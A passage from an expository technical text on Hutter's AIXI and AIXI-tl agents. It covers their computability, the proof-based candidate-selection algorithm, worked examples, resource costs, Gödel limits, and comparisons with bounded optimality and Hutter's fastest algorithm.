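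The remaining difference is the definition of value for an infinite horizon. In the 2005 book, Hutter takes the value for a finite horizon m and lets m grow. For each m, the equation counts a reward only if the environment keeps producing percepts until cycle m. In the limit, it counts only rewards in histories that never end. Leike and Hutter call this the iterative value. Their alternative, the recursive value, counts every reward, weighted by the probability of receiving it.

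Suppose action α gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, while β gives 0.01 and then zeros for ever. An agent that maximises recursive value takes α, but one that maximises iterative value takes β, because iterative value leaves out the reward from a history that ends. Iterative value therefore does not measure expected reward when environments can end, as they can in AIXI's class.

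The value is also harder to compute under the iterative definition. Under the recursive definition, extending the horizon can only add rewards, so a program can extend it while improving its probability estimates and never have to lower its estimate of the total before the division. Under the iterative definition, extending the horizon also removes the past rewards of every environment that has stopped in the meantime. A program may therefore have to revise its estimate at every pause, as with the prior that leaves out programs that stop printing.

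Leike and Hutter turn this into a proof by changing what β does in ν. In each cycle, β now gives a reward of 1, but only after the nth program has printed another symbol. These rewards count towards the iterative value only if the program prints forever. On a suitably chosen universal machine, even an ε-optimal agent's choice then reveals whether the program prints forever, and no series of guesses can settle that question for every program.

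The proof that AIXI is not limit-computable therefore applies to the iterative value with an infinite horizon, for certain choices of universal machine. The 2017 paper mainly uses the recursive value, which it calls "arguably the correct one". Under that definition, the known bounds leave open whether exact AIXI is limit-computable.

| Problem | Level that is enough | Level proved too low |
|---|---|---|
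| Solomonoff's probability for the next bit | 2 | 1 |
| The same, without programs that stop printing | 3 | 2, on some machines |
| Best action in a known environment that never ends | 2 | none |
| ε-optimal action in that environment | 1 | none |
| Exact AIXI, finite horizon or recursive value | 3 | 1 |
| ε-optimal AIXI, finite horizon or recursive value | 2 | 1, on some machines |
| Exact AIXI, infinite horizon and iterative value | 4 | 2, on some machines |
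| ε-optimal AIXI, infinite horizon and iterative value | 3 | 2, on some machines |

### What a computable predictor has to give up

A less ambitious goal is a computable predictor that learns every sequence up to a certain complexity. Legg proves that such predictors exist but cannot be simple. Suppose p learns every sequence that has a program of at most n bits. Any sequence that p fails to learn must then need a program of more than n bits. But a program only a fixed number of bits longer than p can generate such a sequence, so p must be at least about n bits long.

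A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, even if it begins with a million random bits. A predictor has to be complex only if it must learn every sequence up to a given complexity.

Legg also constructs a predictor that comes close to this minimum length. The predictor stores a number h, which is how many programs of at most n bits print forever. To predict the next bit after k bits, it runs all the programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then looks for an output that matches the k bits seen so far and guesses that output's next bit. Once k is large enough, the programs that stop printing no longer reach k + 1 bits, and the predictor is always right about any sequence in the class. Storing h takes at most about n + 2 log₂ n bits, or roughly 1,020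 bits if n is 1,000.

No program can find h for every n. Such a program could combine all these predictors into one that learned every computable sequence, which the diagonal argument rules out. The predictor would also have to run about 2¹⁰⁰¹ candidate programs when n is 1,000. Legg adds that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about such predictors beyond a moderate level of complexity.

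These results concern the sequences on which a predictor does worst. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) shows that a fixed computable predictor ρ also falls behind on average when compared with a normalised mixture that gives positive weight to every computable sequence, on data drawn from that mixture. Suwandi uses logarithmic loss, under which a predictor that gives the correct bit probability q loses log₂(1/q), or 1 when q is one half.

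Suwandi first estimates ρ's probability for each next bit to within 1/8 and chooses the bit that seems less likely. This gives a computable sequence in which ρ never assigns the correct bit a probability above 5/8, so ρ loses at least log₂(8/5), or about 0.68, on every bit. The sequence has some weight w in the mixture, so the data follow it with at least that probability. Over H bits, ρ's average extra loss compared with the mixture is therefore at least

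w · H · log₂(8/5) − 1,

which grows without limit as H increases.

The growth can be very slow. If w is 2⁻²⁰, the bound is below zero until H reaches about 1.5 million bits, and each halving of w doubles that number. Because w can shrink exponentially with the length of the predictor's program, the bound may give no information about a large predictor within any realistic period. Suwandi notes that the bound does not rule out guarantees for a finite horizon, predictors designed for a particular horizon, or predictors for a restricted class of environments.

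### The search that would remain

Suppose we restrict the mixture to environments with programs of at most l bits that need at most time t. The mixture is then computable, and so is the best action for a finite horizon h. Hutter calculates that finding this action takes time of the order of

(number of actions)ʰ × (number of percepts)ʰ × 2ˡ × t.

The first two factors give the number of possible futures, and the third gives the number of programs. With 2 actions, 4 percepts and a horizon of 20 cycles, there are 8²⁰ futures, or about 10¹⁸. Allowing programs of up to 100 bits multiplies this by about 10³⁰, so a single action requires about 10⁴⁸ program runs. Each extra cycle multiplies the work by 8, so doubling the computer's speed would not extend the horizon by even one cycle.

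An agent that computes its actions this way also exceeds the time limit t that it sets for its environments, so its own hypothesis class does not include it. Similarly, the full class does not include AIXI because AIXI is uncomputable.

Part of the difficulty comes from planning rather than from the size of the mixture. Leike and Hutter point out that planning can be undecidable even in partially observable Markov decision processes, where the agent knows the environment's rules but sees only part of its current state.

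Hutter considers this restricted agent useless in practice, even apart from the factor 2ˡ. In chess, it would outperform any player that spends time t searching through all possible moves by brute force, but such a player is very weak when t is reasonable. AIXI-tl instead searches through programs that choose actions, rather than programs that describe environments.

### Little data, much time

AIXI's definition does not account for computation time, and Hutter illustrates the consequences with RSA encryption. RSA encrypts a message using a public number N, the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who has the primes can decrypt the message quickly.

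Suppose AIXI receives a number N and an encrypted message and has to recover the original. A short program can do this by finding the prime factors of N and then applying the standard decryption rule. AIXI needs only enough evidence to pick out this program, so it can learn the task in very few cycles. But if the program finds the factors by trial division and N has 2,048 bits, running it may take about 2¹⁰²⁴ divisions. A program with the primes built in would be fast, but longer by about the number of bits in one of them. AIXI's prior depends only on program length, so it gives more weight to the slow program.

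Hutter regards this separation of data from computation time as a key insight of the theory because it made a simple definition possible. Computation time matters in the real world, so he then constructed AIXI-tl.

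## How AIXI-tl works, step by step

Hutter assumes, as most AI research does, that some program, not necessarily a known one, behaves intelligently while using only a reasonable amount of time t per cycle. Ideally, a single agent would use no more than time t per cycle and do at least as well as every program with the same limit. Hutter suspects that no such agent exists, just as no mixture computable in time t covers everything computable in time t. He therefore aims for an agent that needs time c·t per cycle, for some constant c. If the intelligent program has l bits, c is about 2ˡ, roughly the number of programs of that length. Hutter tries two ways of building such an agent, and the second is AIXI-tl.

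### The first attempt: fewer environments

The obvious approach is to keep AIXI's equation and shrink the mixture. Hutter defines the time-bounded mixture as

ξₜₗ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ) = sum of 2^−ℓ(ρ) · ρ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ) over all environments ρ with programs of at most l bits that run in time at most t.

This mixture dominates every environment within the bounds, just as ξ dominates every environment in AIXI's class. As l and t grow, the bounded mixture approaches ξ. Hutter expects an agent that plans with ξₜₗ to outperform any agent that plans with a single bounded ρ.

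Many problems fit within reasonable bounds. If the task is to find the minimum of a function, the environment only has to compute that function, which is often easy. The sequences in many prediction tasks and the examples in many classification tasks are also easy to generate. Games are harder, because the environment includes the opponent, and a program for a strong opponent may be long and slow. Hutter also gives the chemistry of biomolecules as a difficult case.

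Evaluating the mixture for a single history of k cycles takes time of the order of

(number of percepts) × k × 2ˡ × t,

because the agent has to turn each of the 2ˡ programs into a proper assignment of probabilities. Planning costs far more, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the horizon. But a brute-force planner that already knows the environment has to search the same futures. Not knowing the environment therefore multiplies the cost only by 2ˡ, which is the kind of result Hutter wanted.

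He nevertheless drops this approach, because it is guaranteed to outperform only brute-force planners. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a brute-force planner with time to examine a million positions can look only about four moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. A good chess program uses the same time more selectively, abandoning bad lines early and drawing on stored knowledge of openings and endgames. The bounded mixture is not guaranteed to match such a program.

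Planning is not a problem when the agent only has to predict the next bit of a sequence. The agent then does about as well as any predictor of at most l bits that takes at most time t/2, but only if that predictor starts its calculation afresh in every cycle. Hutter thinks that probably every AI system of practical interest instead stores intermediate results and builds on them.

### The second attempt: fewer policies

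AIXI's definition has another form, which Hutter proves equivalent to the alternating sums and maxima. Since t now stands for the time limit, let k be the current cycle and h the history before it. The value of a program p after h is

V(p, h) = sum of 2^−ℓ(q) · (total reward that p earns from q in cycles k to m) over all environments q that fit h.

AIXI finds the policy with the highest V and takes that policy's next action.

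This form could be limited in either the sum over environments or the search over policies. The first attempt limits the sum. AIXI-tl keeps the whole sum and limits the search to programs of at most l bits that use at most time t per cycle. A good chess program can now be a candidate, however it chooses its moves.

In each cycle, AIXI-tl runs all the candidates and takes the action of the one that outputs the highest estimate of its own future reward. Hutter calls this a "best vote". In the bounded mixture, by contrast, every environment contributes to the score of every action. Running all short programs is an old idea, which Hutter compares to monkeys at typewriters, one of whom eventually writes Shakespeare. The difficulty is recognising the good program, and Hutter regards his criterion for this as the crucial part of the construction.

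Candidates must also handle histories they did not produce. Suppose one candidate would have opened a chess game by advancing the king's pawn, but AIXI-tl followed another candidate and advanced the queen's pawn. The first candidate may still have the best plan for the middle of the game, so AIXI-tl should not discard it. Each candidate must therefore read the actions AIXI-tl took as well as the percepts. A candidate's value after h is the value of letting it choose the actions from that point on.

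The other difficulty is that no program can compute V exactly. Hutter's solution is to have each candidate output an estimate of its own value along with its action. After the history h, the output of a candidate p has the form

p(h) = w₁b₁w₂b₂…wₖbₖ,

where bₖ is the action that p proposes in cycle k and wₖ is its claimed value. The earlier entries are its claims and proposals from previous cycles, which may differ from the actions that AIXI-tl took. Hutter calls programs of this kind extended chronological programs. "Chronological" means that the output for a cycle depends only on what happened before it.

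### Claims that need a proof

A program can output any number as its claimed value. If AIXI-tl simply followed the highest claim, it would follow a program that always outputs a million. Hutter therefore admits only programs that provably never overrate themselves. He expresses this condition as a predicate, VA(p), which stands for "valid approximation":

VA(p) is true if and only if, for every cycle k and every history h of k − 1 cycles, p(h) = w₁b₁…wₖbₖ implies wₖ ≤ V(p, h).

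The condition allows a program to underestimate its own value by any amount. A program that always outputs a value of 0 is a valid approximation whatever actions it takes, because rewards are never negative.

AIXI-tl relies on proofs of VA(p) in a formal logical system, because the condition covers infinitely many histories and testing cannot establish it. A proof is a list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. The system must be able to express statements about Turing machines. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. There are infinitely many possible proofs, so Hutter adds a third limit, under which AIXI-tl considers only proofs of at most lₚ bits.

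Hutter's first paper on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), contains the predicate and the algorithm, but uses "credit" instead of "reward". A shorter paper, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, describes the main idea as using policies that "rate their own output".

### Why good candidates exist

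The condition would be useless if only programs with very low claims could satisfy it. Hutter shows that provably valid programs can have claims as close as we like to the optimal value, the highest V that any policy can achieve. This is possible because the optimal value is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate it from below.

Suppose a program is evaluating a plan and has found two environments that fit the history. One has a 3-bit program and would give a total reward of 2. The other has a 4-bit program and would give 4. Together they contribute 2/8 + 4/16 = 0.5 to the plan's value. A third environment, with a 5-bit program, is still running. If it turns out to fit the history and give a reward of 8, the sum rises to 0.75. If it doesn't fit, or gives no reward, the sum stays at 0.5. Further computation can never reduce the sum, so 0.5 is a safe claim for the plan's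 value.

This depends on two of Hutter's choices. First, he does not divide by the total weight of the history. With the division, the estimate based on two environments would be 0.5 divided by 3/16, or about 2.67. If the third environment then fitted the history but gave no reward, the estimate would fall to about 2.29, and the earlier claim would have been too high. Second, he excludes negative rewards. If the third environment could give a reward of −8, the value could fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

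To build a valid candidate, suppose the agent's last cycle m is fixed, and choose a number i. The candidate runs the first i environment programs for i steps each, on every possible sequence of actions up to cycle m. It ignores any output that has not appeared by then and finds the best plan for the remaining environments. It then outputs the plan's next action and the plan's value. It repeats this calculation in every cycle with the same i, so it carries out the plan whose value it reported. The environments it ignored can only add to this value.

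The argument is the same for every i and doesn't depend on what the ignored programs would have done, so the logical system can prove VA(p) for each of these candidates. As i grows, their claimed values rise towards the optimal value after every history. A given i may work well for early histories and badly for later ones, but AIXI-tl can follow a different candidate in each cycle.

These candidates are very slow brute-force planners, so they show only that good valid programs exist when the limits are generous enough. A useful candidate would have to justify its claims more efficiently. Hutter mentions a program that searches in every cycle for a proof about its present situation. For example, it claims 0.6 if it proves that its plan is worth at least 0.6, and 0 if it finds no proof in time. VA(p) is easy to prove for such a program, because one only has to show that it makes no positive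 claim without a proof.

Hutter's argument uses a finite horizon. Wyeth and Hutter show that the optimal value is also lower semicomputable for an infinite sum of discounted rewards, if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward. If we reverse the sign of every reward, a program can in general approximate the value only from above, so a provisional estimate would tend to be too high. Wyeth and Hutter add that lower semicomputability can help prove that AIXI-tl converges to AIXI, depending on the strength of the logical system.

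### The nine steps

Hutter's algorithm prepares a list of candidates once and then repeats a short loop in every cycle.

1. Write down every binary string of lₚ bits and read each one as a possible proof. Whenever a string is a correct proof of VA(p) for some program p, keep that program.
2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. Put a time limit on each remaining program. If it outputs a claimed value and an action within t steps, leave the output unchanged. Otherwise stop it, set its claimed value to 0 and choose an arbitrary action for it.
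4. Set the cycle number k to 1.
5. Run every candidate on the history so far, and write the outputs on a separate tape that the environment cannot read. Each candidate continues from where it stopped in the previous cycle.
6. Select the candidate with the highest claimed value.
7. Output that candidate's action.
8. Receive the next percept from the environment.
9. Add 1 to k and return to step 5.

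No step computes the universal mixture or simulates an environment. The mixture appears only in the statement VA(p), which the proofs in step 1 establish. Any planning happens inside the candidates, and each can use its own method.

The proof in step 1 is about the program without a time limit, but step 3 imposes one. For example, a program might correctly claim a value of 0.8 now because it would spend 10t steps working out its next move. Step 3 will interrupt that calculation, so the program may never achieve the value it claimed. Requiring a proof of VA(p) for the program with its time limit would solve this problem, though some of the proofs might be longer.

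### One cycle by hand

Suppose AIXI-tl is playing a game in which the only reward is 1 for a win, and its horizon ends with the game. It has four possible moves, A, B, C and D, and there are five programs of at most l bits. All the numbers are invented. The values are multiplied by a common factor, which keeps their order the same and lets us read them as chances of winning.

| Program | Move | Original claim | True value | Proof of VA(p) | Claim in step 6 |
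|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | A | 0.4 | 0.6 | yes | 0.4 |
| P2 | B | 0.7 | 0.75 | yes | 0.7 |
| P3 | none in time | none in time | unknown | yes | 0 |
| P4 | C | 0.3 | 0.9 | yes | 0.3 |
| P5 | D | 5 | 0.1 | no | excluded |

P5 is excluded before the game begins. No chance of winning can be 5, so VA(P5) is false, and a logical system that proves only true statements about programs cannot prove it. AIXI-tl excludes P5 because it never finds that proof, and it doesn't have to show that VA(P5) is false.

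The other four programs now run for at most t steps each. P3 does not finish, so step 3 gives it a claimed value of 0 and an arbitrary move. That move would matter only if every other candidate's claimed value were also 0.

P4 has the best move. It may recognise strong positions by rules that work very well but are hard to analyse. To make a claim it can justify, it calculates a few lines of play to the end and counts only the wins it finds there, which gives 0.3. If we rewrote P4 to claim 0.9 in this position, the claim would be true, but AIXI-tl would exclude the program altogether unless there was a proof of at most lₚ bits.

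Step 6 therefore compares 0.4, 0.7, 0 and 0.3. AIXI-tl selects P2 and plays B.

The opponent replies, and the next cycle begins. There are now fewer ways for the game to continue, so P4 may be able to calculate a larger share of them and raise its claim to 0.8. If P2 still claims 0.7, AIXI-tl switches to P4, which has to continue from a position it would not have chosen. The claims have changed, but the list of candidates and the proofs are the same as before.

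Hutter sees a resemblance between AIXI-tl and human thinking, since people also consider several possible responses, estimate the consequences of each as well as they can in the time available, and choose the best. Unlike AIXI-tl, people don't insist on a rigorous proof for each estimate or search blindly through all possible proofs. Hutter argues that this makes AIXI-tl slower but doesn't make its actions worse.

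### The theorem

To say how good AIXI-tl is, Hutter needs a way to rank programs. For policies in general, he calls p at least as intelligent as p′ if the value of p is at least as high as that of p′ in every cycle and after every history. AIXI is at the top of this ranking by definition. But the ranking depends on V, which no program can compute, so Hutter replaces true values with claimed values:

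p ≽ᶜ p′ if and only if wₖ ≥ w′ₖ for every cycle k and every history h of k − 1 cycles,

where wₖ and w′ₖ are the claims of p and p′ after h. Hutter then calls p "effectively more or equally intelligent" than p′.

This order leaves some pairs of programs unranked. For example, if P1 claims more than P2 in openings and less in endgames, neither ranks above the other. A computer can refute p ≽ᶜ p′ by finding one history after which p claims less, but it cannot in general confirm the relation by checking cases, because there are infinitely many histories.

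Without the condition VA, the order would be meaningless, because a program that always claims a million would rank above every sensible program. Among valid approximations, a program ranks high only if it chooses good actions and can justify them with high claims.

Hutter's Theorem 14 concerns any extended chronological program p that meets three conditions:

- p has at most l bits;
- p uses at most time t in each cycle;
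- VA(p) has a proof of at most lₚ bits.

The theorem states that AIXI-tl ≽ᶜ p for every such p. Here the claimed value of AIXI-tl is that of the candidate it selects.

The theorem follows from how the steps treat p. Step 1 finds the proof of VA(p), so it keeps p. Step 2 also keeps p because p is short enough, and step 3 leaves p's output unchanged because p is fast enough. Step 6 therefore includes p's claim in its comparison, and AIXI-tl takes the highest claim, which cannot be lower than p's. In the example, the highest claim is 0.7, and the other three are 0.4, 0 and 0.3. The theorem holds even though P4 has a higher true value than P2, because the order compares only claims.

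The theorem also gives the resources that AIXI-tl needs:

| Resource | Order of magnitude | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Length of AIXI-tl's own program | log(l · t · lₚ) | The instructions are always the same, apart from the three limits |
| Set-up time | lₚ² · 2^lₚ | There are 2^lₚ strings, and checking each one takes time of the order of lₚ² |
| Time per cycle | 2ˡ · t | There are about 2ˡ possible candidates, and each runs for at most t steps |

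The program is short because it stores instructions for finding candidates, not the candidates themselves, and writing down a limit of a million takes only about 20 bits. The time per cycle no longer scales with the number of possible futures, so a longer horizon does not directly increase it. A longer horizon can still make it harder for a candidate to choose well and justify a high claim within time t. AIXI-tl may need about 2ˡ times as long as it allows each candidate, so it generally exceeds its own time limit and is not one of the programs the theorem covers.

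### What l and t limit

AIXI-tl applies its limits to policies and proofs, not to environments, which are AIXI's hypotheses. The values in VA(p) still come from the full mixture ξ. Many descriptions of AIXI-tl therefore fit Hutter's abandoned first attempt better than the algorithm he adopted. For example, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes it in a LessWrong reference entry as a version of AIXI that "only considers hypotheses of length l that run for less than time t". He is right that AIXI-tl would need only an impossibly large finite computer, rather than an infinite one.

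*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) also applies the limits to the length of the environment's description and to computation time. The paper proposes a family of agents called UCAI, which has no fixed limit on program length and uses models of computation in which every program terminates. It argues that UCAI is more powerful because it covers a more general class of environments. That comparison holds for the bounded mixture ξₜₗ but not for AIXI-tl's definition of value, which also includes environments whose programs may never terminate. AIXI-tl does limit program length, as the paper says, but the limit applies to the candidate programs.

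*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that Hutter considers limits on both environment models and policies. The two kinds of limit can lead to different actions.

Suppose two environments fit the history. In the first, the agent earns rewards by predicting the digits of π. The shortest program for this environment is 100 bits long but too slow for the time limit t, while a faster program for it is 300 bits long. The second environment rewards different predictions and has a fast 150-bit program. Let l be at least 300, and suppose no other programs matter.

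The bounded mixture leaves out the slow program, so the π environment has a weight of 2⁻³⁰⁰. The other environment has a weight of 2⁻¹⁵⁰, which is 2¹⁵⁰ times as much. An agent that plans with this mixture therefore makes the predictions that the other environment rewards.

In the full mixture, the slow program counts as well and gives the π environment a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. This is about 2⁵⁰ times the weight of the other environment, so AIXI predicts the digits of π. AIXI-tl can do the same if one of its candidates calculates the digits by the fast method and has a proof that the fast and slow methods always agree. The candidate can then include the slow program's full weight in its claimed value without running that program. Hutter points out that proofs can establish high values that depend mainly on short, slow programs, even when running those programs would take too long.

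## What AIXI-tl guarantees and what it costs

In every cycle, AIXI-tl runs about 2ˡ candidate programs for up to t steps each. If l is 100 bits and t is 10⁹ steps, one cycle takes about 1.3 × 10³⁹ steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 4 × 10¹³ years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A 100-bit program is about as long as twelve characters of text, which is far too short for a good chess program.

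| Longest candidate | Steps per cycle, with t = 10⁹ | Time at 10¹⁸ steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 13 days |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁹ | 4 × 10¹³ years |
| 1,000 bits | 1.1 × 10³¹⁰ | 3 × 10²⁸⁴ years |

The set-up takes far longer than a cycle. Checking every possible proof of 1,000 bits takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps, as long as 10²⁶⁸ cycles with 100-bit candidates. A proof of VA(p) must include the text of p, so lₚ must be larger than l, and Hutter expects it to be much larger. He concedes that this limits the practical significance of the time per cycle. AIXI-tl runs the set-up only once, whatever its environment, but must finish it before taking its first action.

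Hardware progress would shorten these running times only slowly. Genewein and colleagues report that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. At that rate, it takes 1.7 years of progress to offset each extra bit of program length. If the trend could last that long, it would be about 120 years before a cycle with 100-bit candidates took one second, and about 1,600 years before the set-up with 1,000-bit proofs did.

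### Claimed values and actual rewards

The abstract of *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* calls AIXI-tl "still superior to any other time t and space l bounded agent". Theorem 14 is weaker than this because it compares only claimed values, and only with programs that have a short enough proof of validity. In the earlier game, for example, AIXI-tl could pass over P4's better move without contradicting the theorem.

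AIXI-tl can do worse than its own claimed value. A candidate's claim refers to the value of following it up to the horizon, but AIXI-tl may switch to another candidate before then. Suppose P claims 0.7 and has a true value of 0.75, so AIXI-tl takes P's action. In the next cycle P is still worth 0.75 but can justify a claim of only 0.1, while another candidate, Q, is worth 0.2 and claims 0.2. AIXI-tl switches to Q and, if it stays with Q, achieves 0.2 instead of the 0.7 that P claimed. Both candidates are valid approximations because neither ever claims more than its true value. This could not happen if each candidate's claim were at most the expected sum of its next reward and next claim, but VA(p) does not require this.

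These values are all defined under the universal mixture, so AIXI-tl depends on the choice of universal machine just as AIXI does. A dogmatic prior would mislead it in the same way.

Hutter recognises that some programs may act well but take too long to justify their actions. He doubts that, above a certain level of complexity, a program can find good actions without any justification, but he accepts that it may be unable to turn that justification into a good estimate of its value in a reasonable time. Modern chess programs suggest that this limitation is serious. *From Grind to Grasp* mentions a transformer, a type of neural network, that learned from the values a chess engine's search assigned to moves and now plays strongly without searching. Such a network can estimate its chances of winning, but AIXI-tl needs a guaranteed lower bound. The network would also have to show which environments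 fit the history and how they would reward its plan. If no candidate can do this within t steps, every claimed value is 0 and AIXI-tl acts arbitrarily, although Theorem 14 still holds.

The theorem also compares claims only after the histories that AIXI-tl's own actions produce. Suppose a program plays one chess opening very well but can justify only a low claim on the first move. AIXI-tl then chooses a different opening, and the program never reaches the positions it plays well. Hutter notes that taking over another player's game is usually very difficult, and that it is better to replace a player between games. He expects little trouble in environments with separate episodes.

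### What Gödel's theorems imply

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, proved in 1931, applies to AIXI-tl's logical system, F. If F is consistent, some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in it. His second theorem states that if F is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

AIXI-tl therefore excludes some valid programs. Consider a program G that goes through all candidate proofs in F, checking one per cycle. Its value estimate is 0 until it finds a proof of a contradiction, and from then on the estimate is higher than any policy could achieve. If F is consistent, G's estimate is always 0, so VA(G) is true. But a proof of VA(G) would also show that F is consistent, so F cannot prove VA(G).

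Excluding G does no harm, because G is useless. Adding the same check to a good candidate would make the modified version's validity unprovable too, but the original behaves identically and remains eligible. Incompleteness also doesn't prevent claimed values from approaching the optimal value, since slow planners with provable claims can come as close to it as we like. However, the best program within the limits l and t may have no proof of validity. Hutter mentions this possibility, along with the more ordinary one that the shortest proof is longer than lₚ.

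Gödel's theorems do not show that people could do better than AIXI-tl. The physicist Roger Penrose refined an argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas and concluded from the theorems that the brain relies on physics no computer can simulate. Hutter finds the argument clever and nearly convincing, but thinks it has loopholes. A person who trusts F can accept its consistency as a new axiom, but a programmer can also give that axiom to AIXI-tl. The enlarged system still has truths it cannot prove.

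AIXI-tl depends on F proving only true statements. An inconsistent system proves everything, including VA(p) for a program whose claimed value is always a million. But consistency is not enough. Suppose F consists of Peano arithmetic and the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, F is still consistent. Consider an environment that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and gives a reward when it finds one. F proves that the reward will arrive, so it can certify a program that counts this reward in its claimed value, although the reward never comes.

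The second theorem also complicates Hutter's suggestion that a candidate could search for a proof about its situation in every cycle. To prove VA(p) for such a candidate, F must prove that the results of the search are true. If the search uses F, F cannot prove this in general. If the candidate considers only proofs up to a fixed length, F can prove it by confirming each possible result separately, but that proof may be far longer than lₚ. It is easier to let the candidate search in a weaker system that F can prove sound.

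A time limit creates a similar gap even for questions that a computer can always answer. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) considers whether a program halts within T steps. Let A be a deterministic system that never gives a false answer, and let a program run A on the program's own text. If A answers that the program will not halt in time, the program halts at once; otherwise it runs for ever. If A takes slightly less than T steps, its only safe answer is "don't know". Yet anyone allowed to assume that A is accurate can prove in a few lines that the program does not halt in time. There may therefore be a short proof that A cannot use.

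### A reduction to computational questions

Hutter defends the theory by arguing that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not solve driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has defined those problems precisely. AIXI is his proposal for such a definition, and AIXI-tl is a first step towards computing it. He concedes that he may only have moved the AI problem to a different level, but stresses that he has "reduced the AI problem to (mere) computational questions".

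Critics reply that the whole difficulty lies in the remaining computational questions. In *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a collection of mailing-list messages, one contributor notes that the theorem's "constant factor" covers the work of trying every other program before finding the best one. Another replies that the exponent may be small enough for human-level AI on silicon, but gives no calculation. This is implausible for AIXI-tl as Hutter defined it, because at 10¹⁸ steps a second and t = 10⁹, a one-second cycle allows candidate programs of only about 30 bits, or four characters. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) adds that l would have to grow without limit for AIXI-tl to reproduce AIXI, and the computation time would grow with it.

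Hutter's example of RSA encryption shows how a constant can hide the difficulty of a problem. He points out that with enough set-up time, AIXI-tl could find the prime factors of the public number once, after which decryption is easy. For a 2,048-bit number, a candidate with one of the primes built in needs about 1,024 bits. AIXI-tl would then run about 2¹⁰²⁴ candidates in every cycle, roughly the number of divisions needed to find the factors by trial division.

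The first n binary digits of the number Ω, which Hutter calls the "number of wisdom", encode the answers to 2ⁿ undecidable problems. He also worries that evolution, which has used enormous computing power, might have built something similar into our genes. If human intelligence depends on such information, no one could derive an efficient algorithm from a simple definition of intelligence.

Hutter expects AIXI-tl to behave more and more like AIXI, "in some sense", as all three limits grow. This is plausible when the horizon is finite and one action is best, because valid claims close to the optimal value can then come only from candidates that take that action. It cannot hold for the version of AIXI that uses the iterative value with an infinite horizon. A program can compute AIXI-tl's action for any given limits, so raising the limits would produce a series of guesses that settles on AIXI's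 action, which Leike and Hutter ruled out for that version.

The reduction is an achievement if one accepts the universal mixture as the right standard, since it needs no further assumptions about the environment. But it helps little in finding good programs, because AIXI-tl finds them by exhaustive search.

### Bounded optimality

Hutter suspects that no agent is optimal within time t, and his ranking helps to explain why. Such an agent would have to be at least as good as every rival after every history. Suppose one program plays one chess opening perfectly, another plays a different opening perfectly, and no program can do both in time t. Then no program is best after every history. Prediction has a similar problem, because a program that flips a predictor's guesses takes barely longer than the predictor.

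Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid this problem by giving each program a single score. For a machine M and a set of environments E with given probabilities, a bounded-optimal program is

p_opt = arg max V(p, M, E), over all programs p that M can run,

where V is the expected utility of running p on M. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so one of them must have the highest score. Their example is a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory that plays tournament chess. At least one of its 2^(2²⁶) possible programs has the best expected result, though nobody knows which.

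When time is limited, slow thinking can lower an agent's score. In timed chess, an exhaustive search would eventually find the perfect move, but the player would run out of time first. In Hutter's model, the environment waits for the agent, so AIXI-tl loses no reward for being slow.

In an example with numbers from Russell and Subramanian, an agent can use one of three decision procedures. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 if they finish by the deadline. If the deadline is at 7 seconds, the slowest procedure is best. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the 5-second procedure is better than the slowest. It finishes in time with probability 0.5 and has an expected score of 0.25, while the slowest finishes in time with probability 0.3 and has an expected score of 0.21.

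Bounded optimality is therefore closer to what an engineer wants, but it is only a definition. Someone has to supply the environments and their probabilities, and find the program. Russell and Subramanian prove they can do this for a simple class of machines. AIXI-tl comes with an explicit algorithm and a universal prior, but it exceeds its own time limit by a factor of about 2ˡ and guarantees only high claims. Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality, which extends classical complexity theory's standard of optimality. That standard ignores constant factors, even one as large as 2ˡ.

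### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, shows how to avoid a factor like 2ˡ when there is a formal specification of the right answer for every input x. The algorithm runs three processes in parallel:

- Process A uses 10% of the time to list all proofs. When a proof shows that a program p always gives the right answer within a time bound tₚ(x), A adds p and its bound to a list.
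- Process B uses another 10% to calculate these bounds for the current input.
- Process C uses the remaining 80% to run the program with the lowest bound found so far. It allows one step, then two, four, eight and so on, until a program finishes.

For every program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

5 · tₚ(x) + dₚ · (time to calculate tₚ(x)) + cₚ,

where dₚ and cₚ do not depend on x. If the bound is easy to calculate, the algorithm is at most about five times slower than p on large inputs.

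An older method, Levin search, runs all programs in parallel and checks their answers. This multiplies the running time by a factor of 2^ℓ(p) and requires answers that are quick to check. Hutter's algorithm avoids this factor because it uses proofs to identify the fast programs in advance, so it spends most of its time running one program. Suppose we give it only the standard method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which takes about 2n³ steps. For large enough matrices, it will be at most about five times slower than Volker Strassen's method, which takes about c·n^2.81 steps for some constant c.

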